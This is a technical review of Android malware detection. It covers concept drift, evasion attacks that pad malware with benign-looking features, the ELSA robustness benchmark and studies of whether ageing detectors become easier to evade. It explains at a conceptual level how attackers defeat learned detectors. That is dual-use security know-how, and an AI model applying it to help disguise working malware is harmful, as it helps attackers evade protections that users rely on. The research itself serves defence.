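# Evasion of malware detectors over time: how drift and attack strength combine

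## Malware detectors, concept drift and evasion

A malware detector classifies programs as malware, which does harm, or goodware, which is benign. Traditional antivirus products compare a file with signatures, which are patterns that analysts wrote down after studying earlier malware. To build a learned detector, developers instead collect programs whose class they already know, and a learning algorithm finds regularities that separate the two classes and, ideally, also hold for programs nobody has examined yet.

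Such detectors become less accurate after release because software changes and the training examples no longer represent the programs that arrive. Researchers call this concept drift, or drift. Malware authors can also alter a malicious program so that it still works but the detector classifies it as benign, which is called an evasion attack. Most research has studied these problems separately, although a detector in service faces both at once.

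### From a program to a score

A learned detector's input is a list of numbers, called features, extracted from the program. Static features come from the file without running it, such as the permissions an app requests or the API calls in its code (calls to functions that the operating system offers). Dynamic features come from running the app in a controlled environment and recording its behaviour, often by counting each kind of system call it makes (a request to the core of the operating system). Static extraction takes little computation but can miss code that the app hides or loads later. Dynamic extraction takes more computation and captures only what the app does during the run.

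The standard example of a static detector is DREBIN (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014), which was built for Android phones. Its way of representing apps is still in use. DREBIN extracts eight sets of text strings from an app's compiled code and its manifest, a file that declares what the app contains and needs. The manifest supplies the hardware the app asks for, the permissions it requests, the names of its components and the system messages it listens for. The code supplies calls to functions that Android restricts, the permissions those calls use, calls that often appear in malware, and network addresses. Each app is then represented as a vector with one position for each distinct string in the whole collection of apps, with a 1 if the app contains the string and a 0 if it doesn't. The original collection gave about 545,000 positions, nearly all of them 0 for any one app.

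The learning algorithm, a linear support vector machine, gives every string a weight. A positive weight points towards malware, a negative one towards goodware, and the algorithm picks the weights that leave the widest gap between the two classes in the training data. The score of an app x is then just a sum:

f(x) = the sum of the weights w(s) of all strings s that x contains

The detector flags an app if its score is above a threshold t. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) sets the threshold at zero. Suppose an app contains four strings with weights 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5 (invented numbers). Its score is 1.2, so the detector flags it with a margin, or distance from the threshold, of 1.2. Adding a string with a weight of −0.7 would cut the margin to 0.5, which helps explain why attacks that only add things to a program can work.

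Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms on goodware but lets more malware through. Arp and colleagues tested on 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malware samples and detected 94% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But they split the data at random, so the training set contained apps from the same period as the test set.

### What changes, and why

Each app has features x and a label y, which is either malware or goodware. Drift is a change over time in the joint distribution of x and y. Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues (2025) distinguish three forms of it in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection*.

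- In virtual drift the inputs change, so P(x) differs between two dates, but the link between inputs and labels, P(y|x), stays the same. Their example is a known malware family whose authors rewrite its code.
- In real drift P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same: a combination of features that used to mean goodware now means malware. Here they give the arrival of a new malware family.
- In hybrid drift both change.

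The second example is a little loose, because a new family normally also brings unfamiliar combinations of features, which changes P(x). In practice, most malware drift is probably hybrid. Drift can happen abruptly or in small steps, or old and new patterns can alternate for a while. Old patterns can also return, so a detector's accuracy need not fall steadily.

Concept drift comes from changes in both goodware and malware. Goodware changes as Google revises Android and its API and as developers adopt new tools and habits. Malware families appear, mutate and die out. Some of these mutations are attempts to escape detection, so drift and evasion overlap, and researchers separate them by convention. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, a longitudinal study of Android detectors (2026), treats any change already present in the dated samples as natural drift and counts only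 the further changes that the experimenters make to those samples as an attack.

In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested whether detectors age because new software contains things they have no feature for, using about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021. The number of distinct DREBIN strings in their data grew from roughly 100,000 in the first three months to 3.6 million by the end. They retrained a detector every month in two ways, once with a feature list refreshed each time and once with the list frozen as of early 2015. The two did about equally well for all seven years, even though only some 2,100 of the 20,000 frozen features still occurred in any app at the end of 2021. An old detector's features therefore still describe new apps well enough, but its weights are out of date, mostly because familiar features have shifted in how often they occur and in which class.

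### Testing on the future

For years, researchers usually tested detectors by cross-validation. They shuffled all the apps, split them into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set. When the apps span several years, this lets a detector train on apps newer than some of those it is tested on. If a malware family first appeared in 2016, shuffling will almost certainly put some of its members in the training set, and the detector then recognises other members in the test set. A detector deployed in 2015 could not have trained on any of them.

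Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, which they presented at a security conference in 2019, set out three conditions for a realistic test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, malware and goodware must come from the same dates. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by an API call that did not exist when the malware was written.
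3. The share of malware in the test must be close to its share in the world.

The third condition matters because F1, the usual score in this field, depends on the share of malware in the test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the detector flags). Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of benign apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malware, it flags 80 malicious and 18 benign apps, for a precision of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.81. If 900 are malware, the same detector flags 720 malicious and 2 benign apps, and its F1 rises to 0.89.

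Pendlebury and colleagues took 10% as the share of Android apps that are malware, a rough average of estimates from 6% to 18.8%. On 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, DREBIN's F1 was 0.91 in cross-validation but 0.58 when it was trained on 2014 and tested on 2015 and 2016. With 90% malware in both training and test sets, the scores were 0.98 and 0.94, so an unrealistic mix would have hidden nearly all of this decline. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 in the extended version of *TESSERACT*, and DREBIN's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.47.

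Kan and colleagues warn against using the 10% figure as a universal benchmark, and *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) adds that the figure may no longer hold. The paper also warns of "lucky" splits, where a single choice of training and test dates makes a detector look better than it is, and proposes repeating the test with a window that rolls along the timeline.

A detector tested month by month yields a curve, and curves are awkward to compare. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore introduced the area under time, or AUT. For a score f (usually F1) measured in N successive periods,

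AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k = 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2

AUT averages the scores in each pair of neighbouring periods, then averages the results. A detector with F1 scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 has pair averages of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and so an AUT of 0.70. A detector with a perfect score in every period has an AUT of 1.

AUT is convenient, but it doesn't show how performance changes over time. A detector that scores a flat 0.70 in all four periods gets the same AUT as the one that started at 0.90 and was getting worse. Among real detectors, a neural network had a higher AUT than DREBIN over 24 months (0.64 against 0.58), but DREBIN was better for the first few months.

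### Twelve years without an attacker

How much does a detector lose to time alone? Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 (2015 is missing) and represented them with DREBIN's features, cut down to 4,561. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as goodware if none did. Then they trained several detectors on 2013 and 2014, held back the last month of each year as a test without much drift, and never updated the detectors again. These are the results for LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, averaged over the years in each period:

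| Test period | F1 (%) | Malware missed (%) | Goodware wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months, 2013–14 | 97.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 2016–17 | 59.5 | 50.5 | 1.9 |
| 2018–25 | 47.2 | 64.1 | 1.3 |

The drops in the F1 column may partly reflect a changing mix of samples. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malware and goodware but could not find enough malware in some years, including 2017 and 2024. F1 dropped sharply in those years, and a smaller share of malware lowers F1 by itself. But the share of malware missed does not depend on the mix, and it rose from under 2% to well over half. Scores recovered between 2019 and 2022 before falling again.

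Nearly all of the ageing detector's errors are missed malware, and it rarely flags goodware. Haque and colleagues suggest that goodware behaves more consistently over time, but a later benchmark from largely the same group casts doubt on this. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) measured how far each class had moved from its 2013 distribution and found that goodware had moved more. Goodware could have moved more and still caused few errors if it came no closer to the decision boundary, while malware, which moved less, crossed it. The distance the data moves is a poor guide to the errors that follow, because the direction matters too.

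Detectors also degrade over time when they use dynamic features, which are recorded at run time. In the same benchmark, the F1 of a LightGBM model trained on 2013 data fell from 85.2% in 2014 to 25.3% in 2018–25 with dynamic features, and from 91.6% to 35.7% with static ones.

Drift had a milder effect on Windows malware detection over a shorter span. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a detector trained on three months of data still ranked malware above goodware almost perfectly throughout the later months of a 14-month dataset. Its threshold lost accuracy first, flagging 0.62% of goodware in the worst month instead of the intended 0.1%. The detector caught 70% to 96% of malware from families absent from the training data, depending on the month, compared with 97% to 99% from known families.

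### Evasion and how to measure it

None of the malware in those tests had been altered to fool the detector. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a working malicious program until an already trained detector classifies it as benign.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) set out the vocabulary that most later work uses. The problem space is the set of actual programs, the feature space is the set of vectors that a detector can receive, and a feature mapping φ converts programs to vectors. An attack in feature space looks for a change δ to the vector x that makes the detector classify x + δ as benign, subject to constraints such as a limit on the number of changes (the edit budget). This is a fairly clean optimisation problem, but φ has no inverse that would turn the new vector back into a program. Many programs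 share one vector, some vectors correspond to no program, and a real edit made to change one feature often changes others.

An attack in problem space has to produce a real program. Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on such an attack: the attacker can use only certain transformations, the program must keep its malicious function, it should look plausible to a human analyst, and the changes must survive simple cleaning steps such as the removal of dead code. A success rate from a feature-space experiment therefore measures the detector's sensitivity to changed vectors, some of which may not correspond to any app that could be built. Much of the work on drift and evasion together relies on feature-space experiments.

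Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the detector, including its weights. In a black-box attack, they know little more than its outputs, and often develop the attack against a substitute detector of their own, called a surrogate, hoping it will also work on the target. The attacker's knowledge, number of queries, edit budget and available kinds of change together determine the strength of an attack. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) represents the available changes as an ordering of programs, in which P comes before P′ if the attacker can use those changes to turn P into P′. A stronger attacker can turn the same program into more variants.

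Two measures recur, and it is easy to mix them up. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified samples that the attack turns into errors. Accuracy under attack is the share of all attacked samples that the detector still classifies correctly. As long as an attack never corrects an error by accident, a simple relation connects them:

accuracy under attack = accuracy without attack × (1 − attack success rate)

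Accuracy under attack can therefore fall for two quite different reasons, and one of them has nothing to do with the attacker.

### Two losses at once

In this example, whose numbers are again invented, a new detector catches 95 of 100 malware samples. An attack makes it miss 19 of those 95, a success rate of 20%, so it still catches 76. Some years later, the same detector catches only 60 of 100 new samples without any attack. The table gives three possible outcomes when the attacker tries again.

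| | Caught without attack | Lost to the attack | Caught under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh detector | 95 | 19 | 76 | 20% |
| Aged, losses multiply | 60 | 12 | 48 | 20% |
| Aged, losses add | 60 | 19 | 41 | 32% |
| Aged, losses partly offset | 60 | 6 | 54 | 10% |

If the losses from drift and attack multiply, the attack defeats the same fraction of the malware the detector still catches, so the detector's age has not affected how easily that malware can evade it. If they add, the attack hides the same number of samples out of fewer detected ones, so each detected sample has become easier to disguise. The losses could also offset each other, if an old detector still catches mostly malware that it detects by a wide margin. Accuracy under attack is lower than the fresh detector's 76 in all three cases, so a drop in accuracy isn't enough to tell them apart. Which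 of the three happens in practice, and does it depend on how the data has drifted and how strong the attack is?

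## How added features make malware look benign

More than twenty years ago, Lowd and Meek showed that spammers could get past a filter by padding a message with words common in legitimate mail. The filter added up the evidence from all the words, so enough legitimate ones could outweigh the spam. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, argue that many of today's malware detectors have the same weakness for the same reason. They also cite cases outside Android. Liang and colleagues evaded Chrome's then-current phishing-page classifier by inserting content associated with benign pages. Šrndić and Laskov added content to malicious PDF files and cut one detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

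### Outweighing the evidence

In a linear detector such as DREBIN, each feature contributes to the score independently of the others. If an attacker adds a set A of strings that the app did not contain before, the new score is

f(x with A) = f(x) + the sum of the weights w(s) of all strings s in A

The app with four strings in the earlier example has a score of 1.2, against a threshold of zero. Adding two strings with weights of −0.7 and −0.6 lowers the score to −0.1, so the detector classifies the app as goodware. The three strings that pointed towards malware are still present with the same weights, but the added strings outweigh them.

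The number of additions needed depends on the margin and on the size of the negative weights among the features the attacker can add. If no available string had a weight below −0.25, the same app would need five additions instead of two. Demontis and colleagues used this idea in SecSVM, a version of DREBIN trained to spread the weights more evenly, so that no small group of features can decide the outcome. Evasion then takes more changes, but an attacker who can keep adding features can still evade detection.

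Simple neural networks work in much the same way. The first layer computes several weighted sums of the app's features and sets any negative sum to zero. Herzog and colleagues call these sums channels. Later layers combine the channels into a score. On average, some channels push the score towards malware and others towards goodware, so an attacker can lower it by weakening the first kind or strengthening the second.

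Suppose a network has one malware channel and one goodware channel, and its score is the malware value minus the goodware value. For a malicious app with values of 2.0 and 0.5, the score is 1.5, and the detector flags the app.

- In cancellation, the additions lower the malware channel. Four new features that each contribute −0.5 to it bring it down to zero, and the score falls to −0.5.
- In accumulation, the malware channel stays at 2.0 and the additions raise the goodware channel. Four new features that each contribute 0.4 bring it up to 2.1, and the score falls to −0.1.

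Herzog and colleagues looked for both effects in trained networks. In DeepDrebin, an ordinary network that uses DREBIN's features, cancellation reduced the activity of channels that point towards malware from 28% of cases before an attack to 13% after it. They then trained a different network in which each channel takes the largest value from any single feature instead of the sum, so added features cannot lower it. The strongest attack still made this network miss 96.5% of the malware it had detected, because channels that point towards goodware were active in 71% of cases, up from 63%, and the later layers lowered the score in response. Cancellation therefore contributes to the problem, but preventing it leaves the detector nearly as easy to evade.

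Detectors made of decision trees don't add up features one by one, but added features can fool them too. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, and an added feature can send the app down a different branch. In the same experiments, the strongest attack made two such detectors, a random forest and LightGBM, miss every malicious app they had previously detected. A detector is vulnerable to additions if some added feature can lower its malware score. Developers can design a detector so that this never happens, but it must then ignore all evidence that an app is benign.

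### Why attackers mostly add

An attacker changes a 0 in the feature list to a 1 by adding something to the app. Changing a 1 to a 0 requires removing or disguising something already there. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *REPLICANT* that this may break functions the malware depends on. For example, malware that steals messages needs a way to read them.

Added code and declarations needn't do anything, because a static detector extracts features from code whether or not it runs and from declarations whether or not the app uses them. Dynamic features don't have this weakness, since code that never runs does not appear in a record of the app's behaviour. An attacker would have to add actual behaviour to change them, which is riskier.

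Attackers can also obfuscate an app's existing code, rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is harder to recognise. Pierazzi and colleagues left obfuscation out of their attack because it can make an app look more suspicious. Herzog and colleagues accept that removal and obfuscation are feasible but exclude both from their threat model. Researchers therefore focus on additions partly by convention, and a detector that withstands additions may still fail against obfuscation.

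### From a list of features to a working program

The feature mapping φ has no inverse, so an attacker who has found a benign-looking feature list still needs to find a program that produces it. This difficulty, known as the inverse mapping problem, is much less serious for images, where the attacker can set each pixel directly.

In software, even a small edit tends to bring other changes with it. A new function call may need suitable values to work on, and the code that supplies those values may depend on further components, each of which can leave features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If z is the original program, x its feature vector, δ the change the attacker wanted and T the edit actually made, then

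φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η stands for the side effects. They can move the score in either direction, so an edit meant to make an app look benign may bring in something that looks malicious. The same piece of code can also have different side effects in two different programs, and the attacker usually cannot calculate them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack on a program can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real programs impose on the features. They also proved the converse for attackers who know real edits that can produce any permitted change to the feature list. Attackers can meet that condition for images but seldom for software.

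The first result concerns all the changes that real programs allow, but experiments usually cap the number of changes. If a test permits 25 changed features and a real edit changes 200, the real attack could succeed even though no attack was found in the test. Failure to find an attack also does not prove that none exists, since the search may have been poor.

Pierazzi and colleagues' four conditions for a realistic attack (available edits, preserved function, plausibility and survival of cleaning) can be hard to verify. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice preserved function means that both pass the same set of tests. Checking plausibility is hard to automate and often needs human judgement. The conditions can also conflict. Adding code that never runs is the safest way to keep the malware working, but such code is also an obvious target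 for cleaning.

Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack to meet all four conditions and tested it on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. By adding code taken from benign apps, they evaded both DREBIN and SecSVM, usually within minutes per app. However, Scano, Soi and colleagues later found in *DroidBreaker* (2026) that many earlier attacks on real apps, including this one, often produced apps that failed to build or lost their original behaviour, so the published success rates were too high. Attacks on feature lists are not a reliable proxy for attacks on Android apps either, according to *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS* (2022), a survey of a decade of work.

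### What makes an attack strong

Attack strength has at least four dimensions, so two strong attacks can have little in common. Results at one setting may not carry over to another.

The edit budget is the easiest to vary, but experiments measure it in different units. Some count changed features. Herzog and colleagues count code fragments and allow up to 100 per app. A single fragment may add several features, so a budget of 100 fragments may allow more changes than a budget of 100 features.

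Even an attacker with a large budget may run out of useful edits if only a few kinds are available. McFadden and colleagues distinguish the set of edits an attacker can make from the strategy for choosing among them. They complain that earlier papers often introduced a new set and a new strategy together, so readers couldn't tell which had produced the improvement. When McFadden and colleagues gave every attack the same set of edits, their own strategy still succeeded 20.9% to 39.2% more often than earlier ones, in relative terms.

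An attacker who doesn't know which features a detector uses will waste much of the budget on additions that have no effect. Many detectors consider only a fixed list of features that their developers chose during training. Of the 33,280 benign code fragments in Herzog and colleagues' collection, only 3,143 made a distinct, usable change to the input of a detector with 10,000 features.

They then compared five attacks with the same budget over 30 months, on detectors that they updated monthly. These are the average success rates against all the detectors that additions can fool:

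| What the attacker knows and does | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Does not know the features, adds fragments at random | 62.3 |
| Knows the features, adds useful fragments at random | 82.8 |
| Also obtains scores, first search method | 61.3 |
| Also obtains scores, second search method | 89.5 |
| Knows the whole detector | 96.4 |

Success generally rises with the attacker's knowledge, though the first search method did slightly worse than the blind attack despite having the detector's scores. The comparison isn't quite even, because the blind attack was exempt from some limits on what could be built into a real app. Herzog and colleagues calculated each fragment's effect from stored feature data rather than rebuilding and running every altered app. I think the most important result is the high success rate in the first row, where an attacker who knew nothing about the features still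 defeated most detections.

The fourth dimension is the attacker's query access. Some detectors return a numerical score, which lets the attacker see whether each change helped, while others return only a verdict. An attacker may also be limited to a few attempts, or may prepare on a surrogate and query the real target rarely. Withholding the score offers limited protection. McFadden and colleagues trained an attack on surrogates. It received only verdicts from its targets but still had an average success rate of 78.8% across seven Android detectors.

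### Detection as the edit budget grows

The ELSA benchmark varies the edit budget while keeping the detectors and the malware fixed. It comes from the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a European Union research project. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues turned the benchmark into a contest (*Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*) at SaTML 2025, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The contest had separate tracks for attacks on feature lists, attacks on actual apps, and drift without any attack.

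Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. For the two attack tracks, ELSA supplied 5,000 benign apps and 1,250 malware samples from January 2020 to June 2022. An app counted as malware if at least ten antivirus engines flagged it and as benign if none did. The organisers discarded everything in between, which makes the labels more reliable but removes the ambiguous cases a detector would meet in real use. Detectors could wrongly flag at most 1% of benign apps, which prevented entrants from winning by flagging nearly everything.

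In the first track, the attack could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features in each malware sample's list, within limits meant to keep the malware working. The second track altered the apps themselves. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, report the share of malware that each detector caught:

| Detector | No attack (%) | 25 features (%) | 50 features (%) | 100 features (%) | Altered apps (%) |
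|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| SecSVM | 75.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| C-PCT | 59.6 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| DeepTrust | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 | 77.7 |

DREBIN caught 966 of the 1,250 samples before the attack, six after 25 changes, one after 50 and none after 100. Its feature list has about 1.46 million positions, so 25 changes alter a tiny fraction of it. SecSVM, which has more even weights, still detected 187 of its original 942 samples after 25 changes. This fits the idea that spreading the weights makes evasion harder, though the attack still succeeded on 80% of the samples SecSVM had detected.

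The first 25 changes cause most of the drop in every detector's performance. DeepTrust loses 35 percentage points to them, about 9 to the next 25 and 14 to the last 50. This is probably partly because the most useful changes tend to come early, and partly because malware close to the decision boundary needs only a few changes to evade detection. Malware that is still detected after more changes is the farthest from the boundary.

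At 25 changes, DREBIN detects almost none of the modified malware, so comparing new and old detectors at that level could not show whether age had made it easier to evade. That comparison would need a weaker attack or a more resistant detector.

DeepTrust, which won the first track, uses two neural networks with the same structure. Its developers trained both on altered samples with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training, but used a much stronger form of it for one network. The strongly trained network examines each app first, and if it confidently classifies the app as malware, that decision is final. Otherwise the second network examines the app, with help from a component that detects anomalies. If this second step doesn't produce a decision, the first network's score determines the result. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that changes that deceive one network will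 often fail to deceive the other, because the two have learned to represent apps differently.

Their results support this only in part. The strongly trained network alone caught 47.0% of malware after 25 changes, compared with 43.3% for the full system. The full system caught more after 50 changes (33.8% against 26.6%) and after 100 (19.9% against 12.4%). The single network also flagged 1.7% of goodware, which would have disqualified it, and a detector that flags more of everything will naturally keep more of its detections under attack. Adversarial training seems to account for much of DeepTrust's resistance, while the sequence of networks helps most against larger edits.

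Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe the first track as a worst case, but a stronger attack is possible. ELSA's rules assume an attacker who knows both the features and the model. The attack in the contest had access to the features and unlimited queries to the detector, but it used only the detector's scores to guide its search. An attack that also used the network's internal weights might have pushed DeepTrust below 19.9%.

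### When the attack has to change the app

In a second-track test that its developers ran outside the official contest, DeepTrust still caught 971 of the 1,250 samples after the attack, eight fewer than before. On the face of it, DeepTrust lost three quarters of its detections in feature space but almost none when the attacker had to alter real apps.

The inverse mapping problem may not explain the whole difference, because the tracks differ in other ways too. The second attacker knew neither the model nor its features, and had a different set of edits, which included obfuscation as well as additions. The budgets may also differ. ELSA's rules limit the second attack by the amount of data added to the app, whereas Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe a limit of 100 changed features. With so many differences, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the difficulty of building a working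 app and how much from the attacker's ignorance.

The second track shows that DREBIN is also weak against apps that can be built. An attacker who had to produce such apps, and who didn't know DREBIN's features, still reduced its detections from 966 to 47. SecSVM's detections fell from 942 to 146. The feature-space results exaggerated the damage to these two detectors only slightly.

The ranking of the detectors also changed. C-PCT is a network that developers update in stages while trying to preserve its earlier correct predictions. After 100 changes to the feature list, it caught 0.2% of the malware, and SecSVM caught 5.4%. When the apps themselves were altered, C-PCT caught 35.8% and SecSVM caught 11.7%. A ranking based on changes to the feature list can therefore mislead someone choosing a detector to withstand attacks on real apps.

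DeepTrust's 77.7% was measured against a single, fairly uninformed attack. It doesn't show how close that attack came to succeeding, or how well an attacker who had studied DeepTrust would do. However, the test could also make the detectors look weaker than they are. The organisers' attack kept only edits that let the app build, but an app can build and still lose its malicious behaviour, and it would be wrong to count such an app as a successful evasion.

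Neither attack track separates the effect of the malware's age from the effect of the attack. All the attacked malware was newer than the training data, so the 77.3% that DREBIN caught without an attack already reflects some drift. But the benchmark pools samples from two and a half years into one test set, and the published figures don't show whether the attack worked better on malware from 2022 than on malware from 2020.

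## The view that ageing detectors are easier to evade

An old detector misses much new malware. On one view, the new malware it does recognise is also easier to disguise, so the attack success rate should rise as the detector ages, even if the attacker's skill and edit budget stay the same. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), Sabbah and colleagues conclude that developers should test a detector's resistance to evasion with newer malware as well as stronger attacks. A test at release, on malware as old as the training data, could overstate how hard the detector will be to evade a few years later.

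Most of the evidence for this view comes from two studies. Sabbah and colleagues cover thirteen years of apps but use a weak attack. McFadden and colleagues use a far stronger attack on apps from only four years, and they measure evasion more directly.

### Thirteen years of dated apps

Sabbah and colleagues took their apps from *KronoDroid* (2021), a public dataset of Android software from 2008 to 2020. As Guerra Manzanares (2022) explains in *Machine Learning-Based Detection and Characterization of Evolving Threats*, the dataset's makers gathered 93,894 apps from four collections of malware and three sources of goodware. They installed each app on a real phone and on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. They then opened it and recorded its system calls for one minute without touching it again. An earlier experiment had shown that most apps make more system calls in the first minute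 than in any later one.

The dataset has a phone part and an emulator part, and each includes only the apps that ran on that device. The phone part has 41,382 malware samples and 36,755 benign apps, and the emulator part has 28,745 and 35,246. Most of the apps that failed on the emulator were built for a different kind of processor.

Apps also behaved differently on the two devices. Benign apps averaged about 8,800 system calls on the emulator and 2,900 on the phone, while malware averaged about 7,700 on the emulator and 10,400 on the phone. A result that holds on both devices is therefore less likely to be caused by how the calls were recorded. But every app, old or new, ran on Android 8.0, so the recordings show how a 2010 app behaves on a much later system.

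Sabbah and colleagues used 166 static features (permissions and similar declarations) and 288 dynamic features (counts of system calls). These describe an app much more coarsely than DREBIN's features do.

The labels are fairly rough too. The dataset labels each app as malware or benign according to the collection it came from. When the dataset's makers checked these labels against antivirus results, the check cast doubt on about 4,900 of the benign apps in the phone part, although Guerra Manzanares thinks most of those were false alarms. Sabbah and colleagues report totals that include the doubtful apps.

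The dates matter more for a study of ageing. *KronoDroid* was designed to give each app four dates: the earliest and latest modification of any file inside it, its first submission to the scanning service VirusTotal, and its first sighting anywhere online. Sabbah and colleagues sorted apps by their last update. A malware author can falsify a date stored inside an app. VirusTotal's dates can't be falsified in this way, but they can be late because they depend on when somebody submits the file. *Beyond the TESSERACT* points out another problem with creation dates, that old malware keeps its old date when somebody republishes it.

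None of the available dates is fully reliable. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) also uses the last-modification date because it has the fewest invalid entries, and notes that the public malware files contain only two of the four dates.

Random errors in the dates would mix the years and make a trend harder to see, so they probably didn't create one. The choice of sources is a bigger concern. The collections behind *KronoDroid* cover different periods, so the results of a detector trained on 2010 apps and tested on 2018 apps may reflect a change of collection as well as eight years of drift. Fifteen families make up about 84% of the malware in the phone part, so one large family appearing or disappearing could account for much of the change between two years.

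### A weak attack on seven kinds of detector

Sabbah and colleagues divided the apps by year and ran two main tests. In the same-year test, they trained a detector on some of a year's apps and tested it on the rest. In the cross-year test, they trained it on one year and tested it on later years without updating it. (They also tried retraining, which reduced the decline in some settings.)

They used seven kinds of detector. Two of them, random forest and gradient boosting, combine many decision trees. A third compares each app with the most similar apps in the training data. The other four are neural networks, one convolutional and three recurrent. All the experiments used a single random seed, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary if the same detectors were trained again.

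Sabbah and colleagues prepared the attack without querying these detectors. They trained a simple linear model as a surrogate on the same training data, used it to choose changes to each app's feature list, and gave the altered lists to all seven detectors. They chose this method partly because some detectors, such as those made of trees, have no gradient, the smooth slope in the score that shows which changes would help most. They don't assume that the surrogate's decision boundary resembles the detectors' boundaries. A low success rate could therefore mean that the changes transferred badly, and an attack aimed at each detector separately might do much better.

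Sabbah and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the surrogate's gradient directly, while SPSA estimates it from trial changes. The altered lists had to remain valid, so a permission could only be present or absent, and a count of system calls had to be a whole number that differed only slightly from the original. These rules erased every change that SPSA made to static features and most of its changes to dynamic features on the emulator. SPSA's near-zero success is therefore weak evidence about the detectors, and the main analysis is based on FGSM, which still altered between four and five features per app on average.

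That is a small change compared with the 25 to 100 features in the ELSA contest, although Sabbah and colleagues worked with only a few hundred features. But a weak attack leaves room for the detector's age to increase evasion, which the ELSA attack on DREBIN did not.

### Accuracy under attack and the gap in years

To compare detectors trained in different years, Sabbah and colleagues introduced a measure called RobustDrop:

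RobustDrop = accuracy under attack in the same-year test − accuracy under attack in the later year

Suppose a detector trained on apps from 2012 correctly classifies 80% of attacked apps from 2012 and 60% of attacked apps from 2016. Its RobustDrop for 2016 is 0.20. A positive value means the detector does worse under attack on the newer apps.

They then calculated the rank correlation between RobustDrop and the number of years separating the training apps from the test apps. This statistic compares the order of the values and ignores their size. It is 1 if every longer gap comes with a larger drop, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. These are the results for the cross-year tests with FGSM:

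| Device | Features | Rank correlation with the gap | p-value | Overall RobustDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | Dynamic | 0.681 | 0.010 | 0.180 |
| Emulator | Static | 0.758 | 0.003 | 0.105 |
| Real phone | Dynamic | 0.560 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
| Real phone | Static | 0.692 | 0.009 | 0.096 |

All four correlations are positive and fairly strong, so accuracy under attack tended to fall further as the gap grew, on both devices and with both kinds of feature. The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if the gap and the drop were unrelated. It is below 0.05 in every row, though only just for dynamic features on the phone.

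The p-values match those expected from thirteen data points. Sabbah and colleagues report medians by gap, so they probably reduced the results to one typical value for each gap from zero to twelve years. If so, the correlations describe the general trend well but do not show the differences between detectors and between training years. The zero-year point would also strengthen the trend, because RobustDrop is zero there by definition.

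Detectors trained on the earliest years, roughly 2008 to 2011, lost the most, while those trained on 2012 to 2015 lost less. In the cross-year FGSM tests, the rank correlation between training year and RobustDrop ranged from −0.34 to −0.46 across the four combinations of device and features, so later training years tended to have smaller drops.

This is partly the same finding in another form. A detector trained on apps from 2008 can be tested on apps up to twelve years newer, but one trained on apps from 2018 can only be tested on apps up to two years newer. The longest gaps in the data therefore all come from the earliest detectors, so it is hard to tell whether those detectors did badly because they were old or because apps from Android's first years were poor training data.

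RobustDrop also includes the accuracy that a detector would have lost without any attacker, so the study's best evidence for the view that ageing makes evasion easier is a comparison of the declines in accuracy under attack and ordinary accuracy. With FGSM, accuracy under attack fell more steeply in several settings, especially for early training years and static features. Attack success rates also rose in some of these settings, though not consistently. The results for dynamic features are much less informative, because the attack hardly ever changed a verdict and nearly all of the drop must be ordinary ageing.

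Both kinds of accuracy cover the whole test set, including benign apps, so some of the drop may come from altered benign apps that the detector now flags. Those errors don't help malware evade detection. The share of malware also differs from year to year, which can change overall accuracy by itself if a detector classifies one class better than the other.

Sabbah and colleagues describe an association between the gap in years and the loss of accuracy under attack, but say it isn't evidence that drift causes the vulnerability in general. They also warn that an altered feature list may not match any working app. The rules they list for a valid change don't limit the attack to additions, so it might remove a permission that the malware needs.

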